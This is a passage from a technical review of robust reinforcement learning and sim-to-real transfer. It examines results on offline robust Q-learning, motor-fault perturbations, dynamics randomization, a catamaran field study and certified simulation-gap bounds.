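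The results come from a single trained model, and the score measures how closely the robot's joints follow a recorded demonstration. A robot would lose points for inserting the battery by a slightly different route, but could keep most of them if it followed the recording closely and missed at the last moment. The score is therefore a better measure of how much a change disturbs the motion than of how often the task would fail.

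### Larger gains in an earlier offline test

Some earlier papers reported much larger gains for individual methods. Panaganti and colleagues introduced RFQI, a robust version of the offline algorithm fitted Q-iteration (FQI). Both algorithms learn the value of each action from a fixed dataset, but RFQI allows for a worse next state than the recorded one. Both learned from the same data, and the reported returns are averages over 20 seeded runs.

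In CartPole, when each action had a 40% chance of being perturbed, RFQI collected 75% more reward than FQI. The table gives some results for the simulated robots.

| Change | RFQI | FQI |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| HalfCheetah, joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 5,500 | 4,300 |

RFQI's return on Hopper was almost the same with the changed damping as in the nominal environment. Large differences appear under both action and parameter perturbations.

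RFQI had no advantage in the two Hopper tests mentioned earlier, which changed thigh stiffness and motor range. It also had none on HalfCheetah when joint damping or joint friction changed, although a change in damping had produced one of its best results on Hopper. A method that copes with changes to a constant on one robot may therefore not cope with changes to the same constant on another.

In CartPole, RFQI also did no better than an existing online method that trains in several altered simulators. That is still a good result, since RFQI's data came from a single simulator. An engineer who can freely alter a simulator has less reason to prefer RFQI.

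### How the data and tuning affect this result

The tests on Hopper used two datasets, one a standard public dataset and the other made by Panaganti and colleagues. They made theirs using the agent with the narrowed motor range mentioned earlier, which they also had take a random action 30% of the time. With their dataset, RFQI beat FQI when the motor range changed, but the two did equally well with the public one.

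The narrowed range may explain this difference. A record from a policy that had learned to hop with weaker commands contains useful examples of hopping with weaker motors. FQI had the same examples, so the comparison was fair, but RFQI seems to have relied on their being in the record. The records also differ in other ways, including the number of random actions, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

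Random actions in the data also matter for the CartPole result. The recorded policy again acted at random 30% of the time, so the data includes many wrong pushes and their results. It therefore contains the kind of awkward states that an agent reaches when 40% of its actions go wrong, and data from a flawless expert would contain far fewer of them. These random pushes differ from action perturbations because the data lists the push that the cart actually received.

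Panaganti and colleagues also tuned RFQI's radius over values from 0.2 to 0.6, and found 0.5 best for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 best for HalfCheetah. FQI has no such setting. If they chose the radius using the same tests they reported, the comparison is somewhat biased towards RFQI.

On CartPole and Hopper, RFQI with a radius of 0.5 would be ordinary FQI with a much shorter horizon if its networks learned the exact solution. Both environments are deterministic, so RFQI's uncertainty set is the same as an R-contamination set, which makes robust training equivalent to ordinary training with a smaller discount factor. (The constant added to the rewards disappears because RFQI gives the worst state a value of zero.) With γ = 0.99, the new discount factor is 0.495, so a reward five steps away counts for only 3% as much as an immediate one.

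In practice the networks only approximate it, and the approximation may matter. Still, the formula suggests that it would be worth running FQI with several smaller discount factors, tuned as carefully as RFQI, as a control. A shorter horizon can help offline learning for reasons unrelated to robustness, because errors in the estimated values build up over fewer steps. Without that control, we can't tell whether RFQI's gains come from guarding against worse environments or from a shorter horizon.

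### The safe path along the cliff

Hwang and Hong got their clearest result in CliffWalking. Both of their robust methods learned to keep away from the cliff, although the training environment never replaced their actions with random ones. Ordinary Q-learning and the older method based on full R-contamination did not learn the safe path. Hwang and Hong's methods were also more robust in FrozenLake, where the slippery ice was turned off for training.

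For larger tasks, Hwang and Hong combined their idea with two neural-network algorithms, DQN and DDPG. The new versions earned more reward than the others "for some cases" of action and parameter perturbation. Without perturbation, the standard algorithms sometimes did better, which is expected because the new versions act more cautiously.

The parameter tests were limited to classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole. The walking robots were tested only with action perturbations, so the results do not show how well agents would control a heavier Hopper or a HalfCheetah with stiffer joints.

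Small differences between the curves are also hard to judge. Each curve summarizes 100 test episodes from each of five trained agents, and the shaded band around it covers half a standard deviation on either side. Panaganti and colleagues drew their bands the same way. If results are normally distributed, such a band contains only about 38% of them, so two methods' results can overlap a great deal even when their bands do not touch.

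The comparison in the larger tasks also calls for some caution, because the older robust method had no neural-network version and Hwang and Hong built their own. Their version searches for the worst state by keeping a list of values seen in training and taking the most extreme. It learned poorly, which they attribute to the older method guarding against implausible jumps. The theory supports this explanation, but a better implementation might have narrowed the gap.

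### Does the worst case matter?

One of Hwang and Hong's side experiments raises doubt about why their method works. To test the effect of a poorly trained pessimistic agent, the one that looks for a bad next state, they replaced it with an agent that picks a neighbouring state at random. The main agent did about as well as before on the walking robots.

They read this as a sign of stability, since even a useless pessimist does no harm. It also has a less flattering reading. With a random choice, the main agent learns from the target

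r + γ(1 − R) V(s′) + γR V(x)

where R is the robustness setting and x is a random neighbour of the current state. If x is the state that follows a random action, this is the ordinary update for an environment with random replacement at ε = R, apart from the effect on the immediate reward. The agent prepares for average bad luck and not for the worst case, and in these tests that was enough.

That makes sense, because the tests used random actions, which give a worst-case agent no special advantage. Showing the worst-case agent's value would require testing both versions against an adversary.

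The pessimistic agent takes its own steps in the simulator, and training with it took between 1.6 and 2.5 times as long as with standard DDPG. On Walker2d, the time rose from about 3.2 hours to about 7.9. Running the two agents in parallel could shorten training.

### Faulty motors in robots trained offline

An adversary did far more damage than random errors in Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*. They tested three offline and three online algorithms on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Their fault multiplies each motor's command by its own factor:

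ã_i = (1 + δ_i) a_i

The factors stay fixed for an episode. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, each δ_i lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so a motor can be up to 30% too weak or too strong. The range for Ant is −0.5 to 0.5. Ayabe and colleagues call this an action perturbation, although it is mostly equivalent to changing the motor's gear.

In the random test, every episode has new factors. In the adversarial test, a search looks for the worst combination of factors for each policy. The search starts with a group of candidates, 45 for Hopper and 120 for Ant, mixes and alters them over 30 rounds, and keeps those that lower the return. The adversary only chooses which motors are weak and which are strong, and cannot react during an episode.

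The table gives average returns over the three algorithms in each group, with 1,000 episodes per policy. "Expert" and "medium" describe how well the policy that produced the offline data had been trained.

| Robot and training | No fault | Random fault | Worst fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper, offline, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
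| Hopper, online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah, offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah, offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| HalfCheetah, online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant, offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant, offline, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |
| Ant, online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Random and worst-case faults come from the same range, but worst-case faults reduce returns far more. HalfCheetah agents trained on expert data keep 72% of their return under random faults but only 6% under the worst fault, so a test with random faults alone would make them look fairly robust. Returns under random faults also vary widely between episodes. On Hopper without faults, the offline algorithm TD3+BC averaged 3,597, with a standard deviation of 93 between episodes. Under random faults, the mean fell to 2,027 and the standard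 deviation rose to 1,394, which suggests that some combinations of faults hardly matter while others make the robot fall.

### Is offline training to blame?

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline agents are more vulnerable than online ones. With expert data, this is clearly true of the worst faults on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Hopper both lose about 85% of their return. Under random faults the difference is small, and on HalfCheetah the offline agents still get higher returns than the online ones (7,756 against 5,997).

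The results with medium data weaken the conclusion further. Under the worst fault, HalfCheetah agents trained offline on medium data lose 41% of their return, compared with 42% for online agents. On Ant, agents trained offline on medium data lose less than online agents. Something about the expert data seems to make the agents fragile, rather than offline learning in general.

Ayabe and colleagues suggest that variety in the data explains the difference. An expert repeats the same good movements, so its data contains few examples of the robot off balance. Speed may also contribute, because the medium HalfCheetah runs about half as fast as the expert one, and a slower gait may tolerate more error.

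A third kind of data, which combines the expert and medium records, helps to separate the two explanations. On HalfCheetah without faults, TD3+BC agents trained on the combined data ran about as fast as those trained on expert data alone, with returns of 11,729 and 11,713. Under the worst fault, they scored 2,273, compared with 1,227 for expert data alone. On Ant, the average return without faults was also almost unchanged, while the worst-case average rose from −1,280 to 1,459. Variety therefore seems to help even when the robot is no slower, although the combined record is also twice as large, which may have contributed to the improvement.

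The way the fault sizes were chosen slightly biases the results. Ayabe and colleagues measured how far the performance of offline agents trained on expert data fell at several fault strengths, then chose values at which those agents clearly failed. The large losses in the expert rows therefore partly result from that choice. The comparison between kinds of data is less affected, because the researchers saw a similar pattern for the medium data.

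### Why perturbed data did not help

Online agents often become more robust by training with disturbances, so Ayabe and colleagues tried the same with recorded data. They multiplied the actions in the expert data by random factors, or by the factors the adversary had found, and trained new agents on the result.

Random factors made little difference on Hopper and Ant. On HalfCheetah, the average return under random faults fell from 7,756 to 6,260, mostly because one of the three algorithms learned badly. Adversarial factors made the agents perform far worse. Without any fault, the return fell from 2,533 to 454 on Hopper and from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah.

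The reason is that only the actions in the record changed. The next states and rewards still came from the original actions, so the record no longer matched how the real machine behaves. Suppose the expert commanded a torque of 1.0 and the altered record lists 0.7. The recorded movement is still the one that 1.0 produced, so the agent learns that 0.7 is enough to produce that movement.

This teaches the agent the wrong correction. If a motor delivers only 70% of its command, the agent should command about 1.43 to get a torque of 1.0, if the motor accepts a command that large. An agent that has learned to command 0.7 gets 0.49 from the same motor. Training on the altered record thus makes the fault's effect worse. The scores fit this explanation. On all three robots, the agents trained with adversarial factors did slightly better under random faults, which sometimes strengthen a motor, than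 with no fault.

Useful data would have to show what the faulty robot did. In a simulator, such data is easy to collect by running the policy with weakened motors. On a real robot, someone would have to collect it while the motors were failing. Ayabe and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent first learns offline and then practises for a limited time on the robot, where it can see the effect of its own commands.

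## Whether simulated mismatches represent the gap to the real world

Nearly all the results so far compare a simulator with an altered copy of itself. Hwang and Hong write that shifted simulator settings represent the mismatches between a simulator and the real world well. If so, these results also tell us something about real machines. The claim rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A simulator differs from reality in what the agent senses, how the machine executes actions, how the world responds and what earns reward.
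2. Errors in execution and in physics both amount to a changed transition kernel.
3. Random action changes and shifted constants produce kernels like the real one.
4. A policy that survives these changes is therefore more likely to survive on the real machine.

### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between simulation and the real world into observation, action, transition and reward, as *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* did earlier. Liu and colleagues mainly want to apply this division to language models that operate software. For example, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when users gave instructions in Chinese instead of English, which they count as an observation gap.

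Most people would agree that simulators have errors of all four kinds. The kinds are defined by where errors enter, so transition errors can have different causes. Shifting constants helps only with transition errors caused by a wrong value, not those caused by a missing mechanism.

Random actions and shifted simulator constants also test only for mismatches in actions and transitions. They cannot reveal a mistake in the reward, because the altered simulator scores episodes by the same rule as the original. If that rule counts a loosely inserted peg as a success, it will do so at every perturbation level. *Physical AI* recommends checking simulated successes against physical outcomes.

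### When an error amounts to a changed kernel

Suppose the policy chooses a, and the real motor executes ã with probability q(ã | s, a). If the simulator's physics is otherwise correct, the real kernel is

P_real(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã q(ã | s, a) P(s′ | s, ã)

An error in a simulated mass changes the transition kernel P, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Apart from any direct effect on the reward, such errors affect a policy's return only through this kernel. If two errors produce the same kernel and the same rewards, either can therefore stand in for the other in a test, whatever their causes.

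This reasoning requires the state s to include everything that affects the next state, and some real errors depend on a hidden variable. Many motor controllers limit how fast a command can change. If the policy sends the command u_t, the motor receives

c_t = c_{t−1} + (u_t − c_{t−1}), with the change limited to ±δ

As with sticky or delayed actions, the next state also depends on an earlier command, in this case c_{t−1}, which reached the motor one step before. Adding c_{t−1} to the state would restore the Markov property, but changing a mass or replacing actions at random does not add this variable to a simulator that lacks it.

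### How realistic do the errors have to be?

Researchers were using simulated errors to prepare robots for real ones long before deep reinforcement learning. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, from measurements of how its sensors and motors behaved. They used artificial evolution, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the better performers, to develop small neural networks that avoided obstacles or steered towards a lamp.

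They ran this process with no noise in the simulator, with the amount they had measured on the robot, and with twice that amount. They then ran the networks on the real Khepera and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

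Each mark is an average over only five networks, and the researchers judged the match by eye. One failure is more informative than the averages. A network that evolved without noise circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot ran into things.

A network that evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. When the robot faced the lamp, the light on its two sensors was slightly too weak to make it move. In simulation, the noise occasionally lifted both readings at once and drove the robot forwards. The real robot was less noisy, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp. Jakobi and colleagues conclude that the noise level has to be right. The example also shows that adding noise does not always make a test stricter, since this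 network was nearly optimal in the noisier simulator.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, nevertheless gives a good defence of unrealistic perturbations. Jakobi divides a simulator into features meant to match reality and arbitrary features that exist only because the program needs some value. The designer should vary the arbitrary features so much from trial to trial that a network can succeed only by ignoring them. The realistic features need only small variations, so that the network learns to tolerate modelling errors. The variation has to be between trials because a network can learn to rely on noise that is the same in every trial, as the light seeker did.

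If varying a simulator's arbitrary features between trials works, those features never have to resemble reality. In Jakobi's demonstration, a Khepera robot had to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at a T-junction. The simulator modelled an endless corridor and produced arbitrary sensor readings, different in each trial, where the junction should have been. Networks developed in this simulator still worked reliably on the real robot.

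The method's weakness is that a designer has to notice an arbitrary feature before varying it. Jakobi writes that such features are often accidental by-products of the modelling and can be hard to spot.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used a similar approach with deep reinforcement learning in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They trained a policy to push a puck across a table to a target with a seven-jointed arm, and randomized 95 parameters during training. The masses of the arm's segments ranged from a quarter to four times their defaults, and joint damping ranged from a fifth to 20 times its default.

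They calibrated the simulator very little, and the real and simulated joints moved quite differently when given the same targets. Even so, their best policy succeeded in 89% of 28 real attempts, compared with 91% in simulation. A policy trained without randomization failed in all ten of its real attempts. The random forces and made-up torques described earlier also helped real robots, although they do not copy any particular real error either.

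These successes show that training with unrealistic errors can help, but not that a simulated test predicts what will happen on a real machine. Checking that requires making the same changes in simulation and on the machine.

### A boat tested in simulation and on the water

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a policy for a 1.35-metre catamaran in one simulator, then tested it in a second simulator with separate physics code and on the real boat. The catamaran has one thruster on each hull and collects floating litter between the hulls.

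The experiment used 14 conditions with the same 15 goals in each, for 210 simulated trials and 210 matching field trials. A trial counted as a success if the boat passed within 15 centimetres of the goal on its first approach. Software generated the goals in both settings, so the camera could not affect the comparison.

The table gives most of the conditions. "Effort" is the total size of the motor commands divided by the distance to the goal.

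| Condition | Success, simulation | Success, field | Effort, simulation | Effort, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Right thruster 10% weaker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| Right thruster 30% weaker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| Right thruster 50% weaker | 1.00 | 0.93 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Payload 10 cm off centre | 1.00 | 1.00 | 35.6 | 41.0 |
| Payload 20 cm off centre | 1.00 | 1.00 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
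| Position estimate 0.1 s late | 1.00 | 1.00 | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| Strong image noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| 30% thruster loss, payload at 20 cm and strong image noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 57.1 | 54.9 |
| Trained without the rate limit | 0.93 | 0.73 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| Trained without the rate limit, late position estimate | 0.67 | 0.60 | 60.4 | 64.0 |

The paper defines and discusses one of the thruster conditions as a 30% loss but labels it 20% in its table of results. The 30% figure is very probably right. A quadratic curve through the effort figures for losses of 0, 10 and 50% would also put this condition at 26% to 28%.

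Overall, the simulator predicted well which conditions would require more effort. The simulated and field rankings of all 14 conditions by effort have a correlation of about 0.95. Thruster loss and payload hardly affected success in either setting. The one failure among these conditions occurred with the right thruster at half strength. The boat could not turn sharply enough, so it missed the goal on its first approach and reached it later.

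### Software faults and physical changes

Batista and colleagues imitated thruster loss on the boat the same way as in the simulator, by multiplying the command in software by 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, without damaging a thruster. The close match between the two shows that the simulator was a good model of a boat with scaled commands. It is weaker evidence about physical faults, because a worn motor or a propeller tangled in weed might behave differently.

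The late position estimates and image noise were also software faults. In all seven conditions with only software faults, the simulation and field effort figures differ by at most 2.3. In five of the six conditions with a real payload or a policy trained without the rate limit, they differ by about 3 to 7.

The researchers attached a 5.2-kilogram weight to the real boat. In the simulator, they added 6.25 kilograms, moved the centre of gravity 10 centimetres sideways and raised one of the drag constants by 50%. With the payload 10 centimetres off centre, effort rose by 3.1 in simulation but by 8.1 on the water. The researchers attribute the difference to drag and shifts in the centre of mass that the simulator did not capture.

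A 5.2-kilogram weight placed 10 centimetres off centre would move the loaded boat's centre of gravity by only about 1.3 centimetres. If the simulated shift applied to the whole boat, as the description suggests, it was about eight times too large. The simulated boat was therefore heavier and probably less balanced than the real one, yet it needed less effort, so drag is the most likely explanation.

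This result counts against the idea that shifting a simulator's constants produces kernels like the real one. The researchers knew exactly what they had attached to the boat and still did not find constants that reproduced its effect on effort. A tester who knows only that a robot may carry "some payload" has even less information for choosing constants. The simulated test was still right about success, which the payload did not affect.

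### The rate limit

The most damaging mismatch was the missing rate limit. A microcontroller on the boat limits how quickly the thruster commands can change, so switching from full reverse to full ahead takes up to two seconds. The boat usually moves at about 0.5 metres per second, so it can travel a metre in that time.

Batista and colleagues noticed the discrepancy in preliminary experiments. They measured the signals that reached the motor controllers and added the limit to their simulators. To see how much the limit mattered, they also trained a policy without it and tested that policy with it.

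This policy had learned to steer with thrust that changed instantly, and it swung from side to side when there was a limit on how fast thrust could change. Its unnecessary turning was about 2.2 radians per trial both in simulation and on the water, compared with about 0.2 for the main policy without disturbances. It reached 14 of the 15 goals in simulation and 11 on the water, a difference that could easily be chance, but the turning and the effort show that the simulator reproduced this failure well once it included the limit.

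A standard robustness test would have been much less likely to reveal the problem. Changing the boat's mass, drag or thrust in a simulator without the rate limit does not make the thrust respond gradually. Batista and colleagues did not run such a test on this policy, but its training gives some indication of the likely result. The two policies differed only in the rate limit, so both presumably trained with noisy actions, thruster strength that varied by up to 10%, small shifts in the centre of mass and random outside forces. These variations did not protect the policy trained without the limit.

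In Jakobi's terms, instant thrust was an arbitrary feature of the simulator that the designers did not at first know they should vary. A test with delayed actions might have alerted them to the problem, because a rate limit also makes the boat respond late. But the delay from a rate limit depends on the command. If thrust can change by 1 unit per second, a change of 0.1 takes a tenth of a second and a full reversal from 1 to −1 takes two seconds. A policy that passes a test with a fixed delay could therefore work on the boat if it makes only small corrections but fail if it makes frequent reversals.

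These results come from one boat and one trained policy per simulator version. Batista and colleagues trained the main policy five times and found similar results in simulation, but tested only one of the five on the water.

### What random actions and shifted constants leave out

Peng and colleagues measured how much different kinds of variation mattered for transfer by leaving out one kind at a time during training and testing each resulting policy on the real robot arm.

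| Variation missing in training | Real successes |
|---|---|
| None | 25 of 28 |
| Masses of the arm's segments | 14 of 22 |
| Friction of the puck | 13 of 27 |
| Time between actions | 5 of 17 |
| Sensor noise | 3 of 12 |

Varying mass and friction clearly helped, which supports the usual parameter perturbations. But the two largest drops in performance came from leaving out variable timing and sensor noise, which a test with random actions and shifted masses would not include. There were too few attempts to establish the exact order of these effects, and we do not know how much the results would vary between training runs.

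Simulators are also weak at modeling contact. They usually give an object one friction coefficient, but Peng and colleagues note that real friction can vary across an object's surface, and that the motion can depend strongly on how the surfaces first touch. They tested this by attaching a packet of potato chips to the bottom of the puck, and the policy still succeeded in 91% of attempts. This is a good result for randomized constants, since the simulator contained nothing like a bag of chips. However, it covers only one object in one task, and pushing tolerates more error than fitting a part into a tight hole.

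Most tests use independent noise, but real errors can be **correlated**. *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality With Improved Models* (Meeden, 1998) found that some groups of real sensors err together, and that simulating this improved transfer. To see why correlation matters, suppose that a robot steers by the difference between two light sensors and judges its distance from the lamp by their average, and that each sensor's error has standard deviation σ.

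| Errors | Error in the difference | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.41σ | 0.71σ |
| Identical in both sensors | 0 | σ |

If the real errors are identical, a test with independent noise makes steering harder for the robot than it would be in reality, and judging distance easier. No single value of σ corrects both problems. The same applies to action noise when all the motors share a battery, because they weaken together.

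Perception can fail in ways that have little to do with the size of an error. On the boat, image noise of 50 pixels did almost no harm, and errors in practice stayed within about 10 pixels. The noise did little harm because an error in the image matters less as the boat approaches a bottle. Typical errors in the image and the camera's tilt shift the bottle's estimated position by about a metre from 6 metres away, but by less than 10 centimetres within 2 metres.

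Real cameras also miss bottles because of glare, and bottles drift out of view. In five runs with the real camera, the boat collected 35 of 40 bottles by itself. The researchers had to steer it to the other five because the wind had pushed those bottles out of the search area. The program that chose the next goal kept no record of bottles that were out of view. The main limitation was therefore outside the policy, so perturbing the policy's actions or the boat's physics would not have revealed it.

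### Predicting the ranking and predicting the score

The last step of the argument is only that a policy that keeps working under simulated changes is *more likely* to work in reality. This can be true even when the simulated changes are unrealistic, because a policy that constantly checks and corrects its movements may cope with many kinds of error, including some absent from the test.

Simulated mismatches are enough for choosing between several policies if they rank the policies correctly, but deciding whether any policy is good enough to use requires knowing how well it would score in the real world.

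Peng and colleagues' results show the difference. Their simulated test was itself a perturbation test, with new physical constants in every episode.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomization in training | 51% | 0% | 10 |

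The test ranked the four policies correctly, although the two in the middle are too close to separate with so few attempts. The scores were much less reliable. The simulated score was almost exactly right for the best policy but 51 points too high for the worst. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores is still about 0.99, so even a nearly perfect correlation does not guarantee that simulated scores are accurate.

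*Physical AI* explains that a policy's own reactions amplify any gap between simulation and reality, because each error changes the situations the policy meets next. Even without this amplification, small differences add up over many steps. For example, if two policies have a 0.5% and a 1% chance of failing at each step in simulation, and both chances double in reality, their success rates over 100 steps fall from 61% and 37% to 37% and 13%. The simulation ranks the two policies correctly but overestimates both success rates by more than 20 percentage points.

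Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, make a similar comparison for vision-language-action models, using 120 simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up and places objects. For four of the models, they compared success in simulation with Elo ratings from RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. The two rankings were identical (a rank correlation of 1.00), but the ordinary correlation was only 0.68.

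With only four models, two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in 24, and a 95% interval for the ordinary correlation would run from about −0.8 to 0.99. The models also differed greatly, with simulated success rates from 3.4% to 28.0%, so the result provides little evidence about whether the benchmark could choose between two models of similar quality. Success rates and Elo ratings are also different kinds of measure, so we should not expect a linear relationship even from a perfect simulator.

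The real-world comparison also does not cover the perturbation tests in *RoboLab*, which Yang and colleagues ran only in simulation. Moving the camera on the robot's wrist hurt performance more than moving the external camera. The best model succeeded in 60% of episodes with the wrist camera moved and 85% with the external one moved, while changes in lighting made little difference. The models had learned from real data, so the simulator was the unfamiliar environment, the reverse of the usual situation.

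A simulated ranking of policies should hold in the real world when the real errors affect all the policies in roughly the same way. It can fail when they don't, as with the boat. In a simulator without the rate limit, the policy trained without the limit would probably do at least as well as the one trained with it, but it did clearly worse on the water.

### Measuring the gap directly

Engineers can measure how far a simulator's predictions are from what the machine does, instead of guessing which errors the simulator has. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) computes a single upper bound on the difference between a real system, such as a four-legged robot, and a simple model of it. The bound holds with at least a chosen probability, but it overstates the error in most situations because it has to cover the worst one.

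Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replaced the number with a *simulation-gap function*, which depends on the state and the action. A later version, in Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, allows for randomness. For each state variable i, the function γ_i satisfies

| E[ f̂_i(x, u) ] − f_i(x, u) | ≤ γ_i(x, u)

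Here x is the state, u is the action, f is the simple model's prediction of the next state, and f̂ is the result in a more detailed, random simulator, which E averages. The method has four steps:

1. Choose sample states close enough together to cover the whole range.
2. Try every allowed action in each sample state, once in the simple model and many times in the detailed simulator.
3. Fit a function that lies above all the differences found, but as low as possible.
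4. Add a margin for the states between the samples and for the limited number of repeats.

An engineer can then design a controller for the simple model that tolerates an error of up to γ(x, u) at each step. Sangeerth and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The robot crashed in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs with their earlier method, which ignored randomness, and never crashed with the new one.

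This approach works without anyone guessing the cause of an error. Engineers who had never heard of a rate limit would still have found large differences after sudden changes of command if they had compared the boat's movements with those of a simulator that lacked the limit. But they would have needed data with many different earlier commands, because a function of the present state and action cannot distinguish a thruster that is already running forwards from one that is still in reverse.

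Sangeerth and colleagues have so far compared a mathematical model only with a simulator, which they assume is close to reality, and they leave measurements on real machines to future work. The amount of data such measurements would require is a serious obstacle. Covering the wheeled robot's states at the spacing they give would take a minimum of nearly five million sample states, with 441 actions in each and 1,000 repeats of every action. No physical robot could do that, so a test on a real machine would have to use far fewer samples and would give a weaker guarantee.

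The guarantee also applies to the average path rather than to individual runs. If half of the robot's runs pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the average path goes through it, and the average path can be safe even when individual runs crash. The published bounds are very loose. The wheeled robot can move at most 1 centimetre in one time step of the simple model, but the bound allows a position error of about 11 centimetres. The paper's formula and constants give about 2 centimetres, so the calculation may contain a mistake, but even that is twice the largest movement. The bound also hardly changes with the state or the action, so in this example it is little more useful than a constant.

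Measuring only part of the gap takes much less work than measuring all of it. Chen and colleagues used logs from a physical robot to find which of their test levels matched its real delay and command error. Batista and colleagues similarly measured the rate limit. Such measurements cover only the parts of the machine that researchers choose to examine, but they replace an arbitrary test level with a measured one.
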